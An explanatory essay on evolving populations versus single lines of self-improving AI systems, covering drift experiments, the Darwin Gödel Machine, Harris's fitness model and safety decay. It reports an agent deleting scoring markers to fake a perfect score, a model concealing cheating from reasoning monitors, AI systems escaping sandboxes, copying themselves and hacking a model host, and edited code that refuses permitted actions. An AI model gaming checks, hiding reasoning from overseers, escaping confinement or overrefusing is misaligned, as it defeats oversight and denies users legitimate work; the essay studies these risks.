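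In 2010, Jörg Lässig and Dirk Sudholt constructed a problem and proved that an island model solves it efficiently, while isolated islands and a single mixed population both need exponential time. Islands that exchange members too often behave like one mixed population, and if they exchange members too rarely, all of them may reach dead ends.

Theory therefore gives good support for using several lines to explore different designs. But the line stuck on the Jump benchmark had not lost anything, and crossover helped it find something new, not repair damage. Exchange between islands can even spread accumulated errors, as restarting ten AI lines from one model does.

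### Small populations of digital organisms

In most of these algorithms, the programmer decides how to score a candidate and how strongly to select. In Avida, a system for experimental evolution, small computer programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Copying introduces random mutations. Each new copy replaces a randomly chosen program, which causes drift. Programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants.

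LaBar and Adami (2017), in *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, used Avida to test whether small populations can become less vulnerable to drift. They evolved 100 small populations (100 programs each) and 100 large ones (10,000 programs each) for 100,000 generations. They then took the most common program from each final population, made every possible single mutation in it and measured the effect of each.

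| Effect of a single mutation on fitness | Programs from small populations | Programs from large populations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beneficial | 2.6% | 0.08% |
| None | 40% | 26% |
| Harmful, less than 5% | 11% | 31% |
| Harmful, 5% or more | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Lethal | 33% | 37% |

*Median share of all possible single mutations.*

Slightly harmful mutations, which a small population has trouble removing, were almost three times as common among the possible mutations of programs from large populations as among those of programs from small ones. The average fitness after one mutation was about the same in both groups. Programs from small populations were therefore less prone to slightly harmful mutations, but no better protected against mutation in general.

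LaBar and Adami then exposed all 200 programs to strong drift by starting ten populations of 50 from each program and letting them evolve for 1,000 generations. Fitness fell by a median of 1% in populations started from the small-population programs and 6% in the others. Programs with a larger share of slightly harmful mutations tended to have descendants that lost more fitness (rank correlation 0.80).

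The small populations had not evolved this robustness because it gave them an advantage. LaBar and Adami argue that they simply could not stay anywhere else. A large population can climb a peak through many small improvements and hold all of them, whereas a small one keeps losing small improvements and comes to rest on a peak that it reached by larger steps. To illustrate this, they modelled a choice between two peaks. A population reaches the slightly lower peak in one large step and the higher one in m smaller steps. It tends to settle on the lower peak if its size is below

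N = 1 + (m − 1) × log(1/κ) / (2ε)

where ε is the difference in fitness between the peaks and κ is the rate of beneficial mutations divided by their average benefit. If both are 0.01, the critical size is about 230 for a two-step climb and about 920 for a five-step climb.

The small populations were more robust but gained less fitness, reaching a median of 1.85 times that of the original program, compared with 2.05 for the large ones. When LaBar and Adami compared programs of equal fitness from the two groups' ancestries, those from small populations still had fewer slightly harmful mutations available to them. Lower fitness therefore doesn't explain the whole result, although a less fit program does have fewer gains to lose.

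The experiment shows that a small population does not have to decay indefinitely. However, its smallest populations during the main phase had 100 members, not five, and Avida's fixed population size ruled out a meltdown. The experiment also suggests a defence for AI that requires no extra lines. A developer could build systems in which a fault tends to break something visibly, for example by having components reject malformed input instead of guessing what it means. Faults would then more often be large enough for an evaluator to catch, though such a system might perform slightly worse than one tuned through many small adjustments.

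## Systems that rewrite or rebuild themselves

Hintze ran experiments similar to LaBar and Adami's, but used small language models as the organisms. Some had only about 10,000 parameters, so rebuilding one in every generation took little compute. Larger AI systems already rewrite parts of themselves, mostly as coding agents that edit their own code. Both kinds of experiment show what happens to a line over many generations.

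### Two ways for a model to reproduce

Hintze's replicators differ in what a child inherits. Some, like the self-copying model in the opening section, inherit no weights, only a text genome, which is the program that trains them. They inherit copying errors in that text if the errors are not lethal. In one test, a parent changed "ever" to "evs." in a comment that has no effect on the program, and all 20 of its children carried the change.

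When the weights serve as the genome, a model writes a program that copies the model's weight file and changes a few weights at random. The child inherits the changed weights and uses them to write its own program. Each generation requires only a file copy instead of a training run, so Hintze could follow many more generations.

### A population that selected itself to death

Hintze began with 100 organisms that had text genomes and replicated poorly. Only 5.5% of an organism's offspring were exact copies. Each organism had the same computing budget and used what was left after its own training to produce offspring. Only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms were viable in each of the first three generations, but by the end of the 16-generation run, 92% of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations that improved the training had spread through the whole population.

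In an earlier population with the same ancestor, organisms instead became parents in proportion to how little compute they used to train. One mutant had destroyed its own training settings, so it hardly trained at all and its offspring could not reproduce. In generation 17 this mutant won 99 of the 100 draws for parents, and the population died out in generation 18.

A population of a hundred gave no protection here because almost every place went to one mutant under the selection rule, leaving an effective population size of about 1.02 in that generation. In a hundred isolated lines, the same mutant would have ended only its own line. A better selection rule would also have contained it. Under the computing budget, the mutant could have had at most about 40 offspring, compared with 24 for the ancestor.

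### A perfect score with decay around it

Hintze also followed single lines with text genomes. In one, the genome included a 64-letter controller for a simple game in which an agent catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. The agent has a blind spot, so it has to remember what it saw earlier. A random controller gets about 47% of the 80 trials right, and the best controller that uses no memory gets 77.5%.

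This genome contained a mechanism that changed about four of the controller's letters per copy. The rest of the genome changed much less often. At each step, Hintze sampled 20 offspring, scored their controllers and continued from the highest scorer that could reproduce, always discarding the parent. The score rose from 47.5% to 80% in eight steps and reached 100% at step 107, after 1.25 hours on one graphics processor.

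Parts of the genome that did not affect the score decayed. At step 2, a mutation roughly doubled the computing needed for each copy. At step 97, the mechanism that varied the controller was damaged and could no longer write three of the twelve possible letters. When the line reached its perfect score ten steps later, it was less able to adapt than it had been at the start.

Another line carried 100 facts that did not affect selection. After 300 steps, 26 of the fact entries had mutated, and the model answered 84 of the questions correctly. A third line carried a short story, which shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes. Selection in that line rewarded copying that used fewer resources, so losing part of the story was an advantage.

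### Meltdown, freezing and stalling

Hintze used weights as the genome and evolved populations of 100 on the same block-catching game. Organisms with better controllers were more likely to be chosen as parents, and each chosen parent had one child. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The ancestor had 10,761 weights, so the highest rate changed about one weight per copy and the lowest changed about one weight in every thirty copies.

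Most populations at the highest mutation rate died out in a mutational meltdown. About 70% of the program's text was code for reproducing, so most mutations that altered the text damaged reproduction. At every rate, viable organisms improved from 50% accuracy to an average of only 57–60%.

Twelve populations at the highest mutation rate survived by switching mutation off. Each independently evolved the same two-character change to its program, which turned the rest of the mutation instruction into a comment. An organism with this change has no lethally mutated children, so its descendants take over, but they also stop improving. Hintze then ran 80 more populations in which any child identical to its parent had a fitness of zero, and all of them died out.

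### Did numbers protect these populations?

A population of 100 produces 500,000 offspring over 5,000 generations, while the single line needed about 2,140 to reach a perfect score. Limiting where changes could occur seems to have helped far more than having many members.

However, the two set-ups differed in more than population size, so comparing them does not isolate its effect. The line inherited text, while the populations inherited weights. Mutations in the line mostly affected the controller, whereas in the populations they could affect anything. The line continued from the best of 20 tested offspring, while the populations chose parents by a weighted lottery. Hintze did not run the same set-up with different numbers of members, so the experiments do not show how much a larger population would have delayed the meltdown.

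The evidence about keeping separate populations in reserve is clearer. The populations exchanged nothing, yet twelve developed the same way of freezing, and all 80 in the follow-up died. Separate lines with the same ancestor and selection rule can easily end in the same way.

The models were also tiny and contained almost no knowledge beyond their own genomes. In Hintze's teaching experiment with a real language model of 0.6 billion parameters, the child recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. That took about two days on a rented processor. Hintze estimates that training 100 children, each on five times as much text, would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

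### Coding agents that edit their own code

Current self-improving systems mostly avoid that cost by leaving the model's weights alone and changing the surrounding code, which determines the model's tools, instructions and working methods. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes instead of requiring proof.

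The system starts with one simple coding agent and repeats a loop:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. A separate model reads the logs of the parent's failed tasks and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code, creating a child.
4. The child attempts a set of programming problems.
5. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

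A version's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(a − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the share of problems it solves and n is the number of its working children. A version that solves 50% and already has nine working children has a weight of 0.05. One that solves only 20% but has no children has a weight of 0.047, almost the same. The search therefore keeps returning to neglected versions.

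Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14% to 38% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed or changed.

| System | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system with archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
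| Archive, but the starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Archive, but always edits the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The system without an archive made almost no progress, but it is a weak example of a single line because it replaced its parent with any child that could still edit code, however badly the child scored. The system in the last row is closer to an elitist line, because a bad child never becomes the next parent. That rule alone accounts for about 17 of the 27 points between the systems with and without an archive on SWE-bench Verified. The other 10 points come from the ability to branch from versions that are not the best. Two ancestors of the best agent had scored below their own parents, and a strictly elitist line would have discarded them.

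These numbers are rough. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7%. The full system cost about $22,000 per run on SWE-bench Verified, while the versions without an archive or with a fixed editor each cost about $10,000. Picking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the result. The agent that scored 38% on the small Polyglot sample scored 30.7% on the full benchmark, whereas the starting agent scored about 14% on both.

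Terminal failures were common, though easy to filter out. Only 51% of the children in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the systems without an archive or with a fixed editor.

Scoring failed to detect a goal error in a separate run, in which Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop agents from pretending to have used a tool. Their scoring program looked for markers that the agent's code recorded whenever it actually used a tool. One version removed the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, and got a perfect score without solving the problem. Another version made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. The archive contained both, but a rule that kept only the top scorer would have selected the version that cheated. Agents cheated this way more often when they could see the scoring code.

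Later systems let agents change more of the self-improvement loop. In *Hyperagents* (2026), an agent can also edit the procedure that generates its improvements, which the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators evolve too, because agents can learn to exploit a fixed evaluator. To keep agents and evaluators from drifting off course together, each new evaluator must first pass a check that relies on known correct answers, not on any evaluator.

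### A good version can have poor descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is designed on the assumption that a better coder is also better at improving its own code. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing each version's score with the best score among its descendants. On 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was only 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, compared with 0.444 for SICA, a rival system that builds on its best version.

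The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore scores a version by its clade, meaning the version and all its descendants. If a version solved 5 of 10 problems and its two children solved 8 of 10 and 9 of 20, the clade's score would be 22 of 40, or 55%. This estimate had a correlation of 0.778 with the later success of descendants when estimates based on more tests were given more weight. Without that weighting, the correlations were closer, at 0.512 for the clade estimate and 0.406 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

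With the same number of test attempts, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's final agent solved 56.7% of the problems, the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 53.3% and SICA's solved 50.0%. Each method beat the next by only two problems, so these results show little about which is best. The low correlations matter more for anyone managing several lines, because a developer who closes the lines with the lowest current scores may be closing those with the best prospects.

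SICA's run also ended in something close to a terminal failure. After using 45% of its budget, it kept producing requests too long for its language model to process and could no longer modify itself.

### Using the whole population as evidence

By 2026, researchers were also using populations to diagnose faults. Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *The View from Nowhere* that a population of coding agents had together solved nine more of 60 problems than its best member. Some of that gap is probably luck, since if ten identical agents each solve a problem 20% of the time, there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds.

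Their system compares how all the earlier variants handled a problem before it edits one of them. On one problem, 10 of 17 attempts ended without submitting code. The comparison showed that allowing more retries did not reliably help, and that the agents could finish without checking whether they had produced a solution. The next version included that check.

The resulting agents solved 72.1% of 200 problems from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 68.9% for a system in which only selected parents share their experience. On Polyglot, the scores were 96.7% and 90.8%. Every run of the new method reached a higher best score during the search than any run of the older one. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores for several related systems, but those systems use different language models, so it is hard to attribute the differences to the population method.

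Here too, the benefit depends on exchange, in this case of the variants' records.

### A single line with a hidden test

A single line can also do well if its evaluator is strict. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which rewrites an AI research agent and replaces it only if the new version scores higher on data that the agent never sees. In eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 new versions and accepted seven. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by a version that engineers had developed over two years.

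Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, in which an agent raises its visible score without doing the task better. On a type of task not used for selection, the rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% after repeated self-modification, compared with 39% for the engineers' version.

On two of four outside benchmarks, the line's final version, from step 85, did worse than the version accepted at step 47. Some of that difference may be noise, but it is a reason to store both versions. The engineers' agent wrote all the proposals, so this run does not show whether the improved agents were better at improving themselves.

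### Faults that last for generations

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of inherited faults. Language models repeatedly edited programs that check whether a user has permission to do something. The starting programs were correct, and the edits were meant to reduce the computation they needed. One way was to reuse the result of an earlier permission check instead of repeating it.

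After four generations, the researchers added a new rule under which someone else could withdraw a permission upstream. Programs that relied on remembered results of earlier permission checks could now let through actions that were no longer allowed. Of 24 lines edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 became unsafe. The original programs all still worked because they checked permission each time. The fault had been harmless when it arose, so no test available then would have found it.

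The researchers then followed 48 lines that used archive and selection code from existing systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of them, the system kept selecting an unsafe program through the 100th edit because it relied on scores from before the rule change. Each of those 22 archives also contained a correct program. When the researchers rescored the stored programs under the new rule, all 48 lines selected a correct one. Separate tests still found six of these programs unsafe, so rescoring can miss errors that its tests don't detect.

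Rejecting bad proposals was not always enough either, because under an elitist rule a faulty program stays in use if every proposed replacement also fails. This happened in 14 of 84 repair attempts. Going back to the original program restored safety in all 14. Editing the original also made recovery more likely than editing the faulty version, though how much it helped depended on the model doing the editing.

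Safety can also decline without such a sudden change in the rules. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tracked agents that store and reuse experience from past tasks. Attacks on them succeeded much more often after the early steps, and no model returned to its original level of safety. Safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps. *SEABench* (2026) compared agents' written reasoning before and after self-modification and found that the share that kept to safety limits fell from 40% to 25%. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) suggests that safety training may be too shallow to survive such changes, and that agents rely too heavily on their own past experience.

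Some apparent decay comes from ordinary bugs. In *SEAGym* (2026), one version of an agent solved only 1 of 20 tasks because of a fault in how it passed messages. After a repair, it solved 10 of 20. The final version solved 38 tasks that the broken version could not, and failed only one that the broken version had solved.

No one knows how often lines become unsafe without an attacker or a faulty reward. According to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a proper test would need harmless candidate changes, a fixed set of safety tests, and records of both accepted and rejected versions. The survey also describes a theoretical result that, under certain assumptions, a system that keeps evolving in complete isolation cannot keep its safety unchanged. If that holds in practice, isolating lines would not be enough to keep them safe.

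### Stored versions and live lines

The Darwin Gödel Machine edited only two or four versions at once, to save time, and stored the others as files until it chose them as parents. Its results are therefore evidence for keeping an archive and branching from it, although the system is often described as a population. None of these experiments compares an archive with several isolated lines on the same budget.

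An archive lets a developer return to an earlier version, build on one that looked unpromising, and trace when a fault appeared. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an archive's value depends on how the system uses the stored versions. The correct programs in those 22 archives were no help until someone rescored them. An archive also fails when none of its versions is sound. In one of the permission experiments, a rule change made every stored program incorrect, and the only safe response was to run none of them until an editor produced a repair.

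Keeping several lines live divides the available work among them. If AIDE² had split its 99 proposals among five isolated lines, each would have had about 20. The actual run accepted only two changes in its first 20 proposals. It accepted five more later, each building on the ones before. Five lines might have found different improvements, but no agent could have combined them without exchange between the lines.

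Exchange brings back the risk of shared faults. *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes how unsafe code can pass through several agents before an audit finds it, so the agent caught with it may not have introduced it. This is another reason to track what each change derives from, as Gong and colleagues recommend.

Live lines are most useful when different models build them. The 24 permission-checking lines edited by GPT-5.6 Sol were separate, but 22 failed in the same way. Lines edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted actions instead, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. No editor was reliable in every experiment, though, and in another one the lasting failures came from three lines edited by Qwen3 Coder. Running lines from all three editors would have kept a correct program available after the rule change,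 but the lines edited by GPT-5.6 Sol would have gone on allowing forbidden actions until someone stopped them.

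## When one bad line is enough

A developer who keeps several lines may want at least one to stay sound as a reserve, or may want none to do serious harm. A mix of permission-checking lines from all three editors would have met the first goal but not the second. Adding lines makes a sound reserve more likely, but by itself it also makes serious harm more likely.

Suppose ten lines each go wrong with probability 0.1, independently of one another. The probability that all ten go wrong is 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion. But the probability that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.65, compared with 0.1 for a single line.

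Now add a cause that strikes every line at once, such as a flaw in a shared evaluator, with probability c = 0.05. If each of N lines also fails on its own with probability p, the chance that they all fail is

c + (1 − c) × p<sup>N</sup>

The chance that all ten lines fail is almost exactly 5%, about 500 million times what it would be without the common cause, and adding more lines can't bring it below 5%. Nearly all the benefit comes from the first few lines. One line fails 14.5% of the time, two lines both fail 6% of the time, and three all fail 5.1% of the time. Measured correlations between different models' mistakes suggest that real lines also have a minimum joint failure rate, but they don't show how high it is for inherited faults.

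A shared cause is worse for the reserve than for the chance of harm. In the next table, each line's total risk stays at 10% and only the shared part changes.

| Shared part of each line's 10% risk | All ten lines fail | At least one line fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
| Half | 5% | 45% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Making the lines more different therefore makes them a better reserve but raises the chance that at least one goes wrong. To keep that chance at 10% with ten independent lines, a developer would have to cut each line's risk to about 1%, probably with a tenth of the budget for each.

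### Which goal fits which error

After a terminal failure, the line's last working version still exists and its broken successor does nothing. The developer needs only one sound line or one stored file to continue. The main danger is that the failure spreads to other lines through a shared selection rule, as it did when Hintze's sterile mutant took nearly every place in the next generation.

Keeping other lines in reserve is usually the right remedy for lost capabilities too, because a line that still has a skill can teach it to the others. But a reserve is not enough when the lost skill prevents harm. If a medical assistant stops recognising a dangerous combination of drugs, every copy in use can injure someone, even if other lines still recognise it.

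For a goal error, whether one sound line is enough depends on how bad the harm is and whether anyone can undo it. OpenAI's goblins were a nuisance, and a spare line without them would have been enough to fix the problem. But if a capable system steals money or sabotages its own oversight, a sound line elsewhere doesn't reverse what it has done. In that case, the 65% chance that at least one line goes bad matters more than the one-in-ten-billion chance that they all do.

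### When sound lines can catch a bad one

Sound lines could offset the added risk if they caught the bad one in time. Let d be the chance that they expose a bad line, and that someone stops it, before it does serious harm. Each line then does harm with probability p × (1 − d). With p = 0.1, d must be about 90% for ten lines to be as safe as one unwatched line, and about 49% for two. In general, N lines need a d of roughly (N − 1)/N. The real requirement is higher, because a developer can also watch a single line.

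A catch rate of 90% is hard to reach, because the other lines must lack the fault and it must show up in something that somebody compares. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point out that people can judge increasingly complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to test for. If a system misbehaves once in 100,000 tasks, a comparison over 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing it. The same system would misbehave about ten times a day if it handled a million tasks daily.

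Someone must also be able to stop the bad line. Within one company, the evaluator can cut off the line's computing time. If the line is already out of its makers' control, other AI systems may have to help. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry writes that "fully domesticated" AIs will have to hunt down the feral ones. This is a reason to keep sound lines, but they would have to be about as capable as the bad line, which might do some harm before they stop it.

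A developer can get much of the benefit of comparison by running ten lines and letting only one act in the outside world. As long as the other nine remain confined, the risk stays close to that of a single line. Each confined line still adds some risk, because it could escape. One of Boudry's readers argues that confinement has already failed, citing a system built on OpenAI models that broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

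### Harris's tree of programs

So far each line's risk has been a fixed number. In a population of self-improving systems, the risk depends on which lines get more resources, and Harris has worked out some of the mathematics. He models a program's possible successors as a tree in which each branch has a probability that people cannot control. They control only fitness, which is how much computing they give a program's descendants. The tree only branches outwards, so the population never returns to an earlier program.

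Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent. Start with one unit of computing at a given program, and let Z(s) be the total that its descendants hold after s generations. The lineage exponent is the limit, where one exists, of

Z(s)<sup>1/s</sup>

as s grows. This is the average growth factor per generation over the very long run. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, A's lineage holds 3 units and B's holds 512. The exponents are 1 and 2, so B's descendants take over although A looked three times as good at the start.

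An exponent can fall from parent to descendant but never rise, because the parent's exponent already includes the best any of its descendants will do. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1. Its successor gains or loses 1/2, the next gains or loses 1/4, and so on. A line that gains every time approaches a fitness of 2, but one that loses at the first step never gets above 1, even if it gains at every later step. Its share of the computing shrinks towards zero.

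### What the model proves

Fitness in this model can fall to zero, so Harris adds conditions that prevent this. Suppose every program has at least a fixed probability η of producing a successor no less fit than itself. Then the long-run growth factor is at least η × f*, where f* is the upper limit of the fitness that the population can reach. If η = 0.1, this lower bound is only a tenth of f*, and average fitness may fluctuate forever.

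A stronger condition, which Harris calls η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, one that has the same fitness and only ever produces copies of itself. If this condition holds and fitness has a finite upper limit, average fitness converges to f*, and programs with fitness close to f* end up with almost all the computing.

For example, a program with a fitness of 2 might leave 1% of its offspring as locked copies, while its other descendants all have a fitness of 1.5. The ratio of the locked copies' resources to the other descendants' resources then rises by a third each generation. The locked copies hold 1% of the resources at first, about half after 16 generations and 99.9% after 40, and they are unaffected by anything the other descendants lose.

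The drawback is that almost all the computing eventually goes to programs that no longer change. Twelve of Hintze's populations ended in a similar state when they switched off mutation. In Harris's model, however, programs stop changing near the best reachable fitness, whereas Hintze's populations stopped at whatever fitness they had reached.

Without an upper limit on fitness, locking no longer protects the whole population. Each new program can be so much fitter than earlier programs that its offspring far outnumber all the older locked copies. If 10% of those offspring are locked, 1% keep improving and 89% are useless, then nearly nine-tenths of the population may be useless at any moment, even while average fitness rises without limit.

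### From fitness to harm

High fitness means that people have given a line plenty of computing. To judge whether the outcome is good, Harris adds utility, a program's value to people, which may be only loosely related to its fitness. If average utility at each fitness level is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness, then locking and a fitness limit make expected utility converge to the average utility at f*.

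The guarantee fails if utility has no lower bound, because a line that selection has almost eliminated can still cause a catastrophe. Suppose unfit programs fall to a billionth of the population. If each can do at most a million units of harm, they lower average utility by at most a thousandth of a unit. But a smaller share does not guarantee a smaller loss when the possible harm has no limit. In Harris's extreme case, a single program with zero fitness makes the expected utility minus infinity.

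Even the bounded case may be too optimistic, because Harris weights each program's utility by its share of the population. This weighting suits ordinary work, where a system with a thousandth of the computing power does roughly a thousandth of the good or harm. But if a system breaks into a hospital's records, the damage doesn't shrink in proportion to its share of the machines.

Harris's result on deception is more specific. Suppose that a program's fitness is the sum of what it gains from real capability and what it gains from deceiving its evaluators, and that the two traits evolve independently. Under locking and a fitness limit, both traits rise to their highest reachable values.

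If capability is worth at most 1.0 and deception adds at most 0.2, the most capable deceptive programs grow 20% faster per generation than the most capable honest ones. Starting from one in a thousand, they make up half the population after about 38 generations.

Evaluators can remove deception's advantage by catching enough deceptive programs. If they detect a fraction q of these programs and give those nothing, a deceptive program receives 1.2 × (1 − q) on average, so honest programs are fitter whenever q is above one in six. Similarly, if deception took effort away from capability, the fittest program might be honest. The rule that both traits reach their maximum holds only if the traits are independent.

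Harris suggests rewarding performance on well-defined tasks instead of relying on human judgement. This would remove the reward for fooling people, but Harris accepts that reward hacking would remain. The coding agent that deleted the markers its scoring program looked for was reward hacking without a human judge.

### How far the assumptions hold

Software is easy to lock because it can be copied exactly. But locking works only if the program's fitness stays constant, and a change in conditions, such as the new rule in the permission experiment, can lower it.

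The model also leaves out chance. It tracks expected amounts of computing, which can become very small without reaching zero, so it has no drift and no ratchet. With ten actual successors and η = 0.01, there is a 90% chance that none of them is a locked copy. A developer therefore can't use Harris's theorems to determine whether five lines are enough. The theorems describe the very long run of a population large enough for averages to hold, and they don't specify how long convergence takes.

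Harris also notes that the programs in the model don't communicate, merge, reuse parts of earlier systems, or adapt to what people do. Exchange between lines made a population useful in most of the earlier experiments, so the model leaves out the main benefit of keeping many lines, along with some of the main risks.

The assumption that people control the resources matters most. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains why this control might weaken. Animal and plant breeders have selected for traits that do not affect people's ability to control reproduction, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may affect it.

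### Does competition between AIs favour harmful ones?

That warning is part of a wider argument about evolution and AI. Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that AI systems will evolve by natural selection and so acquire drives to preserve themselves, dominate and accumulate resources. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on that paper, calls a trait selfish if it expands AIs' influence at people's expense, even without any bad intention. For example, an AI might help people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to understand. Developers may adopt these successors because they work better, and unintentionally lose some of their control. On this view, many competing lines are part of the danger, because they give natural selection more variation to act on.

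Boudry and Friederich answer in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that evolution produces selfish creatures only under certain conditions. They compare AI development to domestication, in which people with foresight decide who reproduces and can select for obedience. Even in a ruthless market, they argue, it is not clear that selfish traits would win. But they agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they went "feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

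Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. They are less confident that people will keep that control. In their reply to Boudry, they cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which systems made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators cannot use the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

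Boudry accepts that developers select AI systems by their outward behaviour without fully understanding what produces it, but replies that dog breeders did the same for thousands of years. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because selecting an AI line for general ability may well make it better at misleading its developers, while breeding a better sheepdog doesn't make it better at misleading its breeder.

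Boudry also argues that language models don't really deceive. In biology, a deceiver's reproduction depends on the deception, whereas a deployed model's future does not depend on whether it fools a user. This may be true of a chatbot, but it is much less true of a self-improving line, where a version's score decides whether it has successors. A version that scores well by misleading its evaluator leaves more descendants whether or not it has goals, and that is all Harris's theorem requires.

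### A penalty that hid the cheating

Google has published an example of this kind of concealment. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. The run was small and was not part of the training of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

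| Measure | Change during training |
| --- | --- |
| Words about cheating in the model's reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of solutions that are associated with cheating | up 26% |
| Share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating far less. If cheating grew in proportion to the features associated with it, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, so the penalty on the reasoning is the likely cause. Google cites this case as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

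This happened while a single model was training, but it can also happen when a developer chooses which versions to keep. Suppose 20 of 100 versions cheat, and only two of the 20 do so silently. If the developer discards every version that mentions cheating, 82 remain, of which two cheat. At first, the filter cuts the share of cheats from 20% to 2.4%. But if silent cheating is heritable and silent cheats leave 20% more descendants per generation than the others, they make up half the population after about 20 generations and 97% after 40.

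Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) describes the same effect in pests and germs, where those best at evading eradication go on to reproduce. Comparing lines can have this effect too. If a developer routinely drops whichever line disagrees with the others, the surviving lines will tend to share the same faults. It is safer to find and remove the cause of a disagreement, as OpenAI could do with the reward behind the goblins, than to just drop the line that disagrees.

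### Do rival developers check one another or race?

Competing companies have good reasons to find and publish flaws in each other's products, but they can usually test only released models. Self-improvement happens mostly inside a company, on versions outsiders can't examine, so a rival may see a fault only after several generations have inherited it.

Competition can also make each line riskier, because a developer that stops to test may lose its lead. Suppose careful testing reduces each developer's chance of a serious goal error from 10% to 5%. With two independent developers, the chance that at least one makes such an error is 9.75% if both test carefully and 19% if they race and skip the tests. To reduce that 19% to the 5% risk of a single careful developer, the racing developers would have to catch about three-quarters of each other's faulty systems before they did harm.

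These numbers are only illustrative, and a developer without rivals might not be careful. Nobody outside the company would have the skill to notice its mistakes, either. Still, the example shows that competing lines would be safer than one only if the companies let outsiders test internal versions early enough to matter and agreed on a minimum amount of testing, so that none of them gained by skipping it.
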